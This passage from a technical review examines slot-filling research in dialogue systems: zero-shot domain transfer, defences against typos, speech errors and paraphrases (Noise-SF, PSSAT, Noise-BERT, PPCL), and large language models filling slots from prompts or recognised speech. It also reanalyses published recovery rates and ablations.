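LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a pre-trained model's weights fixed and trains small matrices that adjust its layers. HiCoLoRA trains several such matrices and groups related domains and slots. Lower layers give more weight to the matrices for the most relevant groups, while higher layers combine them all. HiCoLoRA is designed mainly to track a user's requirements over a whole dialogue, and the tests on ATIS and SNIPS are a side experiment.

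HiCoLoRA scored 27 points higher than AdaE on the transfer from ATIS to SNIPS, but standard LoRA with the same pre-trained model, PPTOD, scored 22 points higher than AdaE. As with HiCL and LEONA, most of the improvement came from pre-training. PPTOD was pre-trained on a mixture of dialogue datasets, and if these included ATIS or SNIPS, the test was not fully zero-shot.

The choice of training data can matter as much as the method. LEONA scored 14.4 on SNIPS after training on ATIS, 18.5 after MultiWOZ and 27.6 after SGD. SGD has the most domains of the three, but it is also the largest and has the most informative slot descriptions. Siddique and colleagues concluded in 2021 that models were not yet ready for real use. HiCoLoRA later scored much higher, but after training on ATIS it got the intent and every slot right in only 32% of SNIPS requests.

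## Tests of the defences on noisy utterances

These transfer tests all used clean requests. In *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of defences on noisy requests, comparing nine methods on their Noise-SF data set. One method is gradient perturbation, the technique behind CZSL-Adv, so the results show how much it helps a slot tagger with noisy requests.

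### Where the noisy requests come from

Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) collected noisy text for *RADDLE*, a benchmark of dialogue systems. They showed crowd workers user utterances from MultiWOZ and asked for four new versions of each: a paraphrase, a wordier version, a shorter version and one with typos. They simulated speech errors by converting the text to audio, adding background noise and running a speech recogniser, which got about 30% of the words wrong. Peng and colleagues note that modern recognisers have single-digit error rates in quiet surroundings, so this part of the test resembles use in a car or outdoors. RADDLE contains natural and simulated noise but no adversarial attacks, because nobody chose the changes to make a model fail.

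Liu and colleagues had five students add slot labels by hand. Noise-SF has 861 test requests about attractions, hotels, restaurants and trains, each in a clean version and five noisy ones, with 14 slot types. A manual check found 98% of the annotation correct. One of the hotel requests shows how the versions differ:

| Version | Request | Word labelled as the price |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | can we go ahead and get the cheap one please | cheap |
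| Paraphrase | i want to proceed with the inexpensive place | inexpensive |
| Simplification | cheap one | cheap |
| Verbosity | i 'm thinking about it … a pricing structure on the cheap end | cheap |
| Typos | cen we go ahead and get teh cheep one ? | cheep |
| Speech error | can we go ahead and get the chief one please | chief |

RADDLE's instructions told workers to repeat slot values exactly, but "inexpensive" and "cheep" show that they did not always do this. The speech example is even harder because a model has to label "chief" as a price. In another request, "indian food" became "in d and food", and the annotators labelled "in d and" as the type of food. Noise-SF therefore includes some of the badly garbled values that LAUG's automatic labelling discards.

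### Nine defences compared

The main experiment uses a bidirectional LSTM tagger with a conditional random field. The tagger takes word and character embeddings as input. Liu and colleagues trained it on 56,119 clean MultiWOZ requests. Without any defence, its slot F1 was 95.8 on clean requests and averaged 80.5 on the noisy versions.

Each defence makes an altered copy of every training request. Five of them change the text, by altering characters, deleting words, inserting words, or substituting synonyms or words that sound alike. The other four change the embeddings. Besides gradient perturbation, they include token dropping, which erases the whole vector of randomly chosen words, and two methods that erase random parts of the vectors. The simplest training objective adds the loss on the altered copy to the ordinary loss:

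$$L = L(X, Y) + L(\tilde{X}, Y),$$

where $X$ is the request, $\tilde{X}$ the altered copy and $Y$ the correct tags. (When a defence adds or removes words, the tags change to match.) Liu and colleagues also tried penalising differences between the model's outputs, or its internal vectors, for the two versions. The simple objective usually worked better.

The table gives slot F1 for the three defences that did best, averaged over three training runs, with the recovery rate in brackets.

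| Requests | No defence | Character augmentation | Token dropping | Gradient perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| Typos | 64.3 | 76.3 (38.1%) | 70.9 (21.0%) | 67.9 (11.4%) |
| Speech errors | 82.1 | 84.1 (14.6%) | 84.7 (19.0%) | 84.0 (13.9%) |
| Paraphrase | 88.1 | 87.8 (−3.9%) | 90.1 (26.0%) | 90.6 (32.5%) |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 83.2 (7.4%) | 84.5 (16.9%) | 84.5 (16.9%) |
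| Simplification | 85.9 | 88.1 (22.2%) | 87.3 (14.1%) | 87.6 (17.2%) |

Gradient perturbation improved every score, but it recovered little of the loss caused by typos. Character augmentation, which randomly adds, deletes and replaces letters, recovered more than three times as much. On paraphrases, gradient perturbation recovered about a third of the loss, while character augmentation made the tagger slightly worse.

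Token dropping did better than gradient perturbation on typos and on average, and nearly as well on paraphrases. It needs no gradient, so the direction of the perturbation does not seem essential for handling this kind of noise.

Several defences did little against the noise they imitate. Deleting random words recovered 16.2% of the loss on shortened requests, less than character augmentation. Inserting random words slightly lowered the score on wordy requests. Training with words that sound alike recovered 11.7% of the loss on speech errors, less than any of the defences in the table. Liu and colleagues concluded that simple rules cannot reproduce the varied ways people rephrase a request.

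### Calculating the recovery rate

The recovery rates in the table follow this calculation:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{F_{\text{noisy, with defence}} - F_{\text{noisy, without}}}{F_{\text{clean, without}} - F_{\text{noisy, without}}}.$$

Typos lowered the undefended tagger's score by 31.5 points, from 95.8 to 64.3. Gradient perturbation raised the score to 67.9, recovering 3.6 points (11.4% of the loss), while character augmentation recovered 12.0 points (38.1%).

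The formula printed in the Noise-SF paper instead compares the drop from clean to noisy text with and without the defence. On typos, the drop is $96.7 - 67.9 = 28.8$ points with gradient perturbation and 31.5 without it, so the printed formula gives $(28.8 - 31.5)/31.5 = -8.6\%$. Even with the sign reversed, this does not match the published 11.4%. The published figures match the formula that *PSSAT* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2022) had used on similar data.

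The choice of formula affects which defence looks best. The published calculation counts improvements in a defence's favour even if they also appear on clean text, and gradient perturbation raised clean F1 by 0.9 points. The next table applies both calculations to all five kinds of noise, with the sign of the printed formula reversed.

| Defence | Average noisy F1 | Average recovery, as published | Average reduction in the drop |
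|---|---|---|---|
| Character augmentation | 83.9 | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Token dropping | 83.5 | 19.4% | 13.7% |
| Gradient perturbation | 82.9 | 18.4% | 11.0% |

Gradient perturbation beats character augmentation only on the published recovery rate, an average that gives each kind of noise equal weight. The undefended tagger lost four times as much F1 on typos as on paraphrases, so one point won back on paraphrases counts as much as four on typos. Character augmentation has the higher average F1, which would probably matter more to a developer whose users type on phones.

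### Damaged slot words and damaged context

Liu and colleagues attribute the results to where the noise falls. They say typos mainly damage the words inside slots, while paraphrases and other rewording mainly damage the context. Character augmentation prevents the model from relying on the exact spelling of slot values. Gradient perturbation and token dropping shift or remove embeddings, which the researchers think better imitates changes in the meaning of the context.

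They tested this by counting how many slot values and context words from the clean request were missing or altered in each noisy version:

| Noise | Slot values changed | Context words changed | F1 lost without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 38.5% | 62.6% | 31.5 |
| Speech errors | 27.9% | 17.4% | 13.7 |
| Simplification | 21.3% | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Paraphrase | 19.7% | 52.6% | 7.7 |
| Verbosity | 17.8% | 39.9% | 13.6 |

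These counts support only part of the explanation. Typos change about twice as many slot values as paraphrases, and, except for verbosity, the types of noise that change a larger share of slot values have larger losses of F1. But typos also change more context words than paraphrases, so they damage more than the slots. Some of the "typo" versions are much shorter than the originals. Fong and Ong, in *Assessing the Performance of an Incremental Natural Language Understanding Model*, give an example in which "i would like to leave from stansted airport after 11:45" became "leave stansted air aftr 11:45".

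Verbosity does not fit the pattern, probably because the counts include changes to the original words but not additions. In the wordy version of the Stansted request, the user adds a reason for travelling that ends in "that morning". A tagger could easily mislabel those words as a departure time.

Other experiments also conflict with the idea that taggers depend mostly on the slot words. When Cao and colleagues misspelled one word per SNIPS request, misspelling a context word lowered F1 more than misspelling a slot word, and *NASE* reached a similar conclusion for Chinese. The type of slot may explain the difference. Many MultiWOZ slots, such as areas and price ranges, have only a few possible values, which a model can memorise. Song and book titles in SNIPS are too varied to memorise, so a tagger needs the context.

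### The same defences with BERT

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using BERT embeddings. The undefended BERT tagger averaged 82.6 on noisy requests, only two points above the LSTM version, and scored 67.6 on typos.

With BERT, gradient perturbation raised the average score to 83.1. Its average recovery rate was 2.7%, compared with 18.4% without BERT, and its effect on paraphrases disappeared (90.4 before, 90.3 after). Character augmentation still recovered 36.4% of the loss on typos, bringing the score to 78.0, but it lowered F1 on paraphrased, wordy and shortened requests. Its average recovery rate was 5.9%.

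Liu and colleagues suggest that BERT's vectors already change a lot when a sentence is reworded, and that extra perturbations make them less stable. Alternatively, pre-training may already provide most of the general improvement that gradient perturbation gives a smaller model. Clean F1 rose by only 0.2 points with BERT, compared with 0.9 without it. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern on ATIS and SNIPS, where their adversarial training helped small models much more than BERT.

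### Several kinds of noise at once

A real request can contain a typo, an unusual word and an irrelevant remark all at once. To test such combinations, Liu and colleagues used the TextFlint toolkit to add typos, synonyms and irrelevant text to SNIPS requests. They combined character augmentation with each of the two best embedding-level defences. The LSTM tagger's F1 on clean requests was 93.9.

| Noise | No defence | Character augmentation and gradient perturbation | Character augmentation and token dropping |
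|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 55.7 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Synonyms | 80.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |
| Irrelevant text | 71.2 | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Typos and synonyms | 47.5 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Synonyms and irrelevant text | 60.5 | 75.6 | 71.3 |
| Typos and irrelevant text | 38.5 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| All three | 33.0 | 56.6 | 52.9 |

On requests with all three kinds of noise, character augmentation and gradient perturbation together raised F1 from 33.0 to 56.6, a recovery rate of 38.8%. The tagger still scored 37 points lower than it did on clean requests.

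The best defence to combine with character augmentation depends on the data. On irrelevant text, character augmentation alone recovered 12.3% of the loss and gradient perturbation alone 25.6%, while the two together recovered 48.0%, more than the sum of their separate gains. On typos, almost all the benefit came from character augmentation, which scored 77.7 alone and 75.9 with gradient perturbation added. On Noise-SF, the best pair was character augmentation with token dropping, at 27.0%.

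Some of the improvement on SNIPS occurred because a program generated the test typos, which were much like the ones in the augmented training data. Character augmentation alone recovered 57.6% of the loss on these typos, compared with 38.1% on the typos that people wrote for Noise-SF. LAUG's tests showed a similar gap between simulated and real noise.

The training objective can also worsen performance on clean text. When Liu and colleagues penalised the SNIPS tagger for giving different outputs on a request and its misspelled copy, clean F1 fell from 93.9 to 76.3. The same penalty slightly improved clean F1 on Noise-SF.

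### PSSAT: learning new wordings from Twitter

PSSAT is designed to make training requests sound more like those of real users without a separate rule for each kind of noise. It generates new wordings in four steps, using BART, a language model pre-trained to restore damaged text.

1. Dong and colleagues continue BART's training on text from two collections of Twitter posts. One copy learns to fill in single hidden words. Another learns to fill in longer stretches around a post's keywords, and can put several words in place of each gap.
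2. Both copies then rewrite parts of the labelled training requests. They leave the slot values alone, so each value keeps its label and every new word gets the tag O.
3. A tagger trained on the original and generated requests labels the generated ones again. The system keeps only those where the tagger's labels agree with the automatic ones.
4. The final tagger trains on the original requests and the remaining generated ones.

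BART turned "i 'll be leaving kings lynn after 13:15" into "i 'm gonna leave kings lynn @ 13:15". Other results were less natural, such as "i am sorry for a hotel please".

Dong and colleagues tested PSSAT on four of RADDLE's kinds of noise, leaving out typos. With an LSTM, average F1 rose from 84.0 to 87.0. The average recovery rate was 27.0%, compared with 16.3% for the best simple augmentation method they tested. PSSAT's recovery rate fell to 14.8% without the training on Twitter text, 18.7% without the context rewriting, 22.8% without the single-word rewriting, and 22.2% without the filter.

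The Twitter text mattered even more with BERT, raising the recovery rate from 4.3% to 18.8%. A rate of 18.8% is much better than gradient perturbation achieved with BERT, but PSSAT requires a second language model and a large amount of generated text.

With the LSTM, PSSAT's advantage over gradient perturbation is less clear. Dong and colleagues did not include gradient perturbation, but its scores in the Noise-SF paper average 86.7 on the same four kinds of noise, close to PSSAT's 87.0. The baseline in the PSSAT paper was 0.6 points lower than the Noise-SF baseline on each kind of noise. Against the Noise-SF baseline, PSSAT's recovery rate would be about 23% instead of 27%, compared with 20% for gradient perturbation.

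Dong and colleagues also checked 500 outputs by hand and found 48 errors with PSSAT and 60 with the baseline. The most common errors involved slot values, with 19 for PSSAT and 23 for the baseline. PSSAT never rewrites slot values, so the training requests it generates contain no new examples of misspelled or misheard values.

On SNIPS with three kinds of noise combined, PSSAT raised F1 from 45.7 to 53.9. Dong and colleagues describe one of the three as words replaced by others that sound alike. However, the scores for that noise alone match those that Liu and colleagues list under spelling errors, so it is uncertain which of the two the combined test contained.

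### Noise-BERT: contrastive loss and adversarial training together

Noise-BERT, from Zhao and colleagues, combines the two main ingredients of CZSL-Adv, a contrastive loss and gradient perturbation, and tests them on noisy input. It first creates noisy copies of the training requests by changing characters, words or whole sentences. BERT then trains on these requests with two preparatory tasks: predicting hidden slot values, weighted 0.6 in the combined loss, and classifying requests as clean or noisy, weighted 0.4.

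The model then learns to label slots. The contrastive loss $L_{cl}$ has much the same form as mcBERT's. It pulls a request's vector towards the vector of its own noisy copy and pushes it away from noisy copies of other requests. This trains the model to treat clean and noisy wording alike, which the template-based loss in CZSL-Adv does not. The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ has the same form as in CZSL-Adv. The final objective is

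$$L = 0.3\,L_{cl} + 0.7\,L_{adv}.$$

Noise-BERT averaged 83.95 on RADDLE's five kinds of noise. PSSAT averaged 82.07 when Zhao and colleagues ran it with its authors' code. Removing parts of Noise-BERT gave these scores:

| Version | Clean | Typos | Average on noise | Drop from clean to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96.16 | 71.15 | 83.95 | 12.21 |
| Without contrastive loss | 93.16 | 65.11 | 79.66 | 13.50 |
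| Without adversarial training | 91.52 | 62.96 | 78.10 | 13.42 |
| Without slot prediction | 92.46 | 64.75 | 79.22 | 13.24 |
| Without noise detection | 92.67 | 65.42 | 78.69 | 13.98 |
| Without either preparatory task | 91.37 | 64.24 | 78.25 | 13.12 |

Removing adversarial training lowered average F1 on noisy text the most, by 5.9 points, and Zhao and colleagues present this training as the most important component. But F1 on clean text also fell by 4.6 points, so most of the decline reflects a worse tagger in general. The gap between clean and noisy text grew by only 1.2 points. Removing the contrastive loss had a similar effect, lowering F1 by 4.3 points on noisy text and 3.0 on clean text.

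The ablation also conflicts with the results for a plain BERT tagger. In the Noise-SF experiments, BERT with no defence scored 96.2 on clean requests and averaged 82.6 on noisy ones, well above every reduced version of Noise-BERT. Removing one component should not lower the scores more than removing all of them. Differences in the version of BERT or in the training settings may explain the conflict, but readers cannot tell from the table how much each component would add to an ordinary tagger.

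The full Noise-BERT scores about 1.4 points higher than that plain tagger on noisy text. BERT with character augmentation scored slightly higher than Noise-BERT on average (84.7) and much higher on typos (78.0 against 71.15). Zhao and colleagues compared their model with noise-aware training, the method on which Liu and colleagues based their character augmentation. Zhao's version of that training scored 64.7 on typos, whereas the LSTM tagger with character augmentation scored 76.3 in the Noise-SF paper. Neither paper explains this gap, which is larger than Noise-BERT's lead on typos.

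On SNIPS requests with both typos and irrelevant text, Noise-BERT scored 59.1 and PSSAT scored 54.3. Liu and colleagues' LSTM tagger with character augmentation and gradient perturbation scored 63.8 on a test with the same two kinds of noise.

### Later results on the same benchmark

*DemoNSF* (2023) introduces a model that generates the slot values as text. The model trains on extra tasks such as restoring a noisy request to its clean form, and each input includes similar examples from a pool of noisy requests. The model's F1 was 95.7 on clean requests, 76.6 on typos and 87.6 on speech errors. The test sets have about 300 requests each, compared with 861 in Noise-SF, so small differences from the earlier models mean little.

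Fong and Ong used the same data to test incremental taggers, which label each word as it arrives so that an assistant can respond faster. Their main model, TAPIR, can revise its earlier labels. It scored 95.3 on clean requests, about the same as DemoNSF, but only 60.4 on typos and 71.7 on speech errors. A slower model that relabelled the whole request after every word scored 66.2 on typos and 74.7 on speech errors. Letting TAPIR wait for one more word before labelling raised its typo score to 62.7. Both models were trained only on clean text, so it is unclear how much of the drop on noisy requests came from incremental labelling and how much from the lack of noisy training data.

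### Noise combined with an unseen domain

The experiments on Noise-SF, PSSAT and Noise-BERT did not hold out a domain. The training requests in Noise-SF cover the same four domains as the test requests, and Liu and colleagues did not report separate scores for each domain. All the recovery rates above therefore measure resistance to altered input in domains the models saw in training.

Liu and colleagues point out that Noise-SF could also support tests across domains. A researcher could train a tagger on three of the domains and test it on clean and noisy requests from the fourth. The test would be small, with only 74 attraction requests and few slot types, but it would show whether the losses from noise and transfer overlap. The combined loss may be smaller than the sum of the two, because a typo does no further harm in a slot that the model would have missed anyway.

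RADDLE's own tests combine noise with a shortage of labelled data, but they are not zero-shot. They give a dialogue model only 50 training examples from each domain. The best model, Soloist, had also trained on other collections of dialogues. Its joint goal accuracy fell from 53.2 on standard requests to 40.3 on paraphrases, 36.8 on speech errors and 22.7 on typos. RADDLE also tests unfamiliar slot values and requests outside the system's domain, but separately from the noise.

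*More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* (2023) uses SGD-X, a benchmark in which 15 of the 21 test services are absent from training. SGD-X rewrites the descriptions of services and slots but not the user's words, so it measures sensitivity to how developers word those descriptions. *Revisit Out-Of-Vocabulary Problem for Slot Filling* (2023) combines contrastive losses with augmented training data to handle slot values absent from training, a different problem from unseen slot types.

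*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* tested zero-shot intent classification on noisy text, but did not test slot filling. It measured the effect of typos and also found that swapping adjacent words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text.

The closest slot-filling experiment tests transfer to new languages. Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, trained a model on labelled English requests and tested it on noisy requests in languages including German, Spanish, French and Hindi. They collected errors that people had corrected on Wikipedia and inserted them into the test requests. Language experts judged whether the altered requests were realistic, and the researchers dropped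 Chinese and Japanese because too many were unrealistic.

Their method, Robust Contrastive Pretraining, continues the pre-training of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on sentences from Wikipedia and a site for language learners, each paired with its corrected version. The model predicts hidden words in both sentences, and a contrastive loss pulls their vectors together. The model then trains on labelled English requests. The most successful variant also trains on copies of these requests with the mixture of English noise that Sengupta and colleagues had developed. The table shows slot F1 on noisy requests from multilingual versions of ATIS and SNIPS.

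| Training | ATIS | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Clean English requests only | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| With pre-training on corrected sentences | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| With pre-training and the contrastive loss | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| With noisy English requests | 74.6 | 66.4 |
| With pre-training, contrastive loss and noisy English requests | 80.7 | 70.2 |

The contrastive loss added nothing on ATIS and one point on SNIPS. Most of the improvement came from noisy data, either in pre-training or among the labelled English requests. Cooper Stickland and colleagues did not test both uses of noisy data together without the contrastive loss, so the effect of adding the loss to both is unknown.

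On ATIS, the full method raised clean F1 from 71.5 to 84.1 and noisy F1 from 62.3 to 80.7. The usual formula gives a recovery rate of 201%, because noisy F1 rose by about twice as many points as the noise had removed. The gap between clean and noisy scores is more informative, and it fell from 9.2 points to 3.4. The method therefore improved both transfer to new languages and resistance to noise. However, the slot types were the same in every language, so this experiment did not test noise on unseen slots.

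## Robustness of large language models and speech models

The taggers in these tests, like the earlier zero-shot models, learned from thousands of labelled requests. A large language model can fill slots without such training if a developer describes the slots in its prompt. This makes it easier to add a new domain, but typos and misheard words still cause errors, and the model can also make mistakes that a tagger cannot.

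### Filling slots from a prompt

*Speech-based Slot Filling using Large Language Models* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical prompt, which lists the slot types with short definitions, gives the user's request, and tells the model to return any slots in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. For the Portsmouth request, the answer should be `{"track": "portsmouth", "artist": "paul smith", "service": "google music"}`. For a request that contains none of the listed slots, it should be `{}`. The prompt can also include a few labelled examples, which influence the answer without changing the model's weights.

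The Concept Tagger also takes slot descriptions as input, but it first trains on labelled requests from source domains. A prompted language model has no source domains, so every domain is a zero-shot case and every slot type is unseen. However, its training text includes a great deal about songs and restaurants, and may include public test sets such as SNIPS. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of a tagger trained on six SNIPS domains.

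The distinction between seen and unseen slots also matters when a developer fine-tunes the model. Sun and colleagues chose five slot types at random from SLURP, a collection of requests to a home assistant, and held out every request containing one of them. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on 2,000 of the remaining requests and tested it on the held-out ones. Its SLU-F1 score, which gives partial credit for nearly correct values, was 52.1 with slot descriptions in the prompt and 4.9 without them. The low score without descriptions is unsurprising, since the model was never given the names of the new slots.

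Descriptions helped two much smaller models far less, raising GPT-2 from 0 to 8.9 and Flan-T5-base from 0 to 4.3. In the published version of the paper, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared their models with a larger Flan-T5. Their best 13-billion-parameter model beat it by 17.6 points on unseen slots, so the small size of GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base probably accounted for much of the earlier gap.

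*Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) separates the effects of the name and the definition in a description by replacing the name with an invented word, such as "vfeld", and keeping the definition. It tests categories of speech, such as acknowledgements, but the same method would suit uninformative slot names such as "object type".

### Invented values and wrong formats

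A BIO tagger can only label words that are in the request. A language model generates its answer, so it can return a value that the user never gave. It can also correct a misspelled value, such as "cheep" for "cheap". The correction would help an assistant find a hotel, but it would count as an error in a test that requires the exact words of the request.

Language models also tend to return too many slots. In Sun and colleagues' tests, prompted models usually had higher recall than precision. For abstract slots such as a news topic, they often returned almost the whole request. Hacioglu and colleagues saw an extreme case with the small model Llama 3.2 1B. Before fine-tuning, it found 73% of the slots in call-centre conversations, but only 4% of the slots it returned were correct.

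An answer in the wrong format can be useless even if the model has identified the slots. Sun and colleagues treated any answer without valid JSON as empty. LLaMA-13B could not follow the instructions at all until they fine-tuned it.

Large language models can also lose track of words when labelling slots. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7b to write one slot label for each word of a request, which required the model to count the words as it wrote. Numbering the words and labels raised slot F1 from 86.0 to 94.3 on ATIS and from 89.1 to 94.5 on SNIPS. Intent accuracy changed by less than half a point, so many of the earlier slot errors were probably failures to match labels with words.

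*DE-NER* (2026) reports that small changes to the wording of a developer's instructions can also make prompted models unstable at finding names in text. A developer can limit this by keeping the wording fixed, as with the question templates in generative prompting.

### ChatGPT on noisy requests in 2023

In *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of language models on noisy slot filling. Their data set, Noise-LLM, takes from RADDLE 30 clean requests and 30 requests with each of five kinds of noise. They compared ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with PSSAT, the tagger trained on rewritten requests. They also gave ChatGPT two kinds of examples: whole sentences with their slots labelled, and single slot values with their types. The table shows slot F1.

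| Requests | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with example sentences | ChatGPT with example values | PSSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.1 | 71.4 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 96.4 |
| Typos | 34.3 | 40.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Speech errors | 39.3 | 60.0 | 70.6 | 55.4 | 85.7 |
| Paraphrase | 38.4 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 75.6 | 91.5 |
| Simplification | 40.1 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 89.7 |
| Verbosity | 37.2 | 55.6 | 61.8 | 71.8 | 85.8 |

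When given no examples, ChatGPT's score fell from 71.43 on clean requests to 40.65 on requests with typos. This loss of 31 points is close to PSSAT's 28, and the two models also lost similar amounts on speech errors. ChatGPT did worse than PSSAT on these two kinds of noise mainly because its score on clean requests was lower. It lost considerably more than PSSAT on paraphrases and wordy requests. Dong and colleagues found that it tended to label too many words as slots in wordy requests.

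With 30 requests per condition, each request makes up more than 3% of the test, so only large differences are informative. When given example sentences, ChatGPT even scored higher on text with speech errors than on clean text. The scores in the two columns with examples are also somewhat inflated, because each column shows the best of six ways of choosing examples, judged on the test requests themselves. Across all 12 combinations, the clean score ranged from 53.7 to 78.4.

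The evidence that examples help with typos is more convincing, because even the worst combination scored 51.7, 11 points more than ChatGPT without examples. Some of these combinations used only clean examples, so ChatGPT did not need misspellings in the prompt to handle them better. ChatGPT also scored higher overall with random examples than with the most similar ones in all six comparisons. Dong and colleagues suggest that the noisy requests had little in common with any available example, so variety was more useful than similarity.

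Dong and colleagues combined different kinds of noise in SNIPS requests. ChatGPT scored 59.7 on clean requests, 42.1 on requests with typos and 26.1 on requests with three kinds of noise. Adding examples raised the last score to 30.7.

These results are for models from 2023. Current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have no published scores on Noise-LLM, and the 2023 scores are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

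### Prompt perturbation consistency learning

Qiang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on labelled requests and then tested them on three kinds of perturbation:

- Oronyms replace words with others that sound alike, as in "review aul alarms" for "review all alarms".
- Synonyms come from WordNet, a dictionary of related words.
- Paraphrases come from a language model built to reword sentences.

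They changed at most three words when adding oronyms or synonyms, and discarded altered requests that an automatic measure rated too different from the original.

Their defence, prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), trains the model on pairs of clean and altered requests. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, the model produces a probability distribution over possible tokens. Let $p_j$ be the distribution for token $j$ given the clean request, $q_j$ the distribution given the altered one, and $m_j$ the average of the two. The consistency loss is the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

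$$L_{JS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, m_j) + \mathrm{KL}(q_j \,\|\, m_j)\Big).$$

Suppose the model gives the label "time" a probability of 0.9 and "other" 0.1 for a word in the clean request, but 0.5 each in the altered request. The divergence is about 0.10. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same, even if both favoured the wrong label. The full objective therefore includes the ordinary losses on the clean and altered requests, $L_C$ and $L_P$:

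$$L = \lambda_1 L_C + \lambda_2 L_P + \lambda_3 L_{JS}.$$

A paraphrase can differ in length from the original, so the two answers may not line up token by token. When they don't, Qiang and colleagues average the distributions over each answer before comparing them. Averaging discards the order of the labels, so the term cannot detect when the right labels are attached to the wrong words.

The table shows results for LLaMA-7b on MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant requests from Amazon. Each figure is the drop caused by the perturbation, as a percentage of the clean score. "Altered copies" means training with $L_C$ and $L_P$ but without the consistency loss.

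| Change | Intent, no defence | Intent, altered copies | Intent, PPCL | Slots, no defence | Slots, altered copies | Slots, PPCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oronyms | 16.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 40.8 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Synonyms | 13.9 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 9.7 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Paraphrases | 8.6 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 6.4 |

On average, PPCL removed 59% of the intent drop and 69% of the slot drop. About four fifths of the improvement came from training on altered copies and the rest from the consistency loss. Without $L_P$, the consistency loss had little effect, reducing the intent drop for oronyms only from 16.7% to 15.7%.

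The consistency loss reduces the amount of training data needed. With 3,000 to 6,000 altered requests, PPCL matched or beat training on about 50,000 altered copies in five of the six comparisons. The exception was slot filling on paraphrases, where the larger set reduced the performance drop to 4.2%.

The same generators produced the training and test perturbations, which in LAUG's tests made defences look better than they were on real speech. Qiang and colleagues also report only relative drops for the retrained models, so their results do not show whether PPCL changed scores on clean requests.

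Some of the drops may come from faulty labels. In one test, a paraphrase turned "create an alarm for today at ten am" into "set a reminder for today at ten am". The model predicted a calendar entry, which is a reasonable reading, but the test counted this as a mistake. After PPCL training, the model predicted an alarm again, so in this case the defence taught it to ignore what may be a real difference in meaning.

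Qiang and colleagues' paraphrases of SNIPS requests lowered LLaMA-7b's slot F1 from 94.4 to 55.6 and a joint BERT model's from 96.7 to 58.7. When Sengupta and colleagues' staff paraphrased SNIPS requests by hand without changing the slot values, BERT lost only two points. Qiang and colleagues generated and labelled their paraphrases automatically, which may account for much of the larger drop.

LLaMA-7b was not clearly more robust than BERT, despite being far larger. On MASSIVE, its slot-filling performance dropped less than BERT's for oronyms (41% against 47%) but slightly more for synonyms and paraphrases.

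### Errors in recognised speech

Sun and colleagues tested language models on actual speech recognition output instead of edited text. They transcribed SLURP recordings with four sizes of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, with word error rates from 14.6% to 33.4%. GPT-4, with one example in its prompt, scored 53.6 on correct transcripts, 47.0 with the best recogniser and 41.3 with the worst. Flan-T5-base, fine-tuned on all the training data, fell much further, from 86.3 to 66.5 and then 56.4, but still outscored GPT-4 at every error rate.

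A model with a high clean score can lose more points, so comparing models with similar clean scores is more informative. With 100 examples in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 65.8 on correct transcripts and 57.4 on those from the best speech recogniser, a drop of about 8 points. Flan-T5-base, fine-tuned on 2,000 requests, dropped about 14 points, from 68.9 to 55.2. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 was more robust to recognition errors, though the version tested dates from March 2023.

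Sun and colleagues also developed a way to fine-tune models for noisy transcripts. A recogniser can return a ranked list of possible transcripts, and a word that is wrong in the first may be right in a later one. In one request, the recogniser heard the name "Pawel" as "power", but its fourth transcript had the name right. They put several transcripts into each prompt during both training and use. LLaMA-13B, fine-tuned on 2,000 requests, produced these scores on recognised speech:

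| Training input | SLU-F1 |
|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 56.7 |
| Top recognised transcript | 54.5 |
| Top 3 | 57.5 |
| Top 5 | 58.1 |
| Top 10 | 60.6 |
| Top 20 | 60.0 |

Training on only the top transcript was worse than training on correct text, possibly because it sometimes trains the model to write "Pawel" when the input contains only "power", which encourages guessing. With ten transcripts, the correct name is more likely to appear in the input. However, smaller models handled the longer input poorly, and using ten transcripts lowered Flan-T5-base's score from 55.2 to 35.2.

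Their second method searches the recogniser's list of transcripts for known slot values from a database and adds any matches to the prompt. This raised LLaMA-13B's score from 56.7 to 62.6, and combining it with ten transcripts gave 63.5. The database contained every value in SLURP, including those in the test requests. That may be realistic for a user's contacts, but no assistant has a complete list of song titles or event names, so the gain would probably be smaller for such slots.

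### Slot filling directly from audio

A speech language model takes audio as input, without a separate transcript. Hacioglu and colleagues built one by connecting a speech encoder to Llama 3.2 1B through an adapter, a smaller network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. They trained it on scripted call-centre conversations. The prompts often listed the slots to look for, including up to five that were absent from the audio, so that the model would learn not to fill every slot listed.

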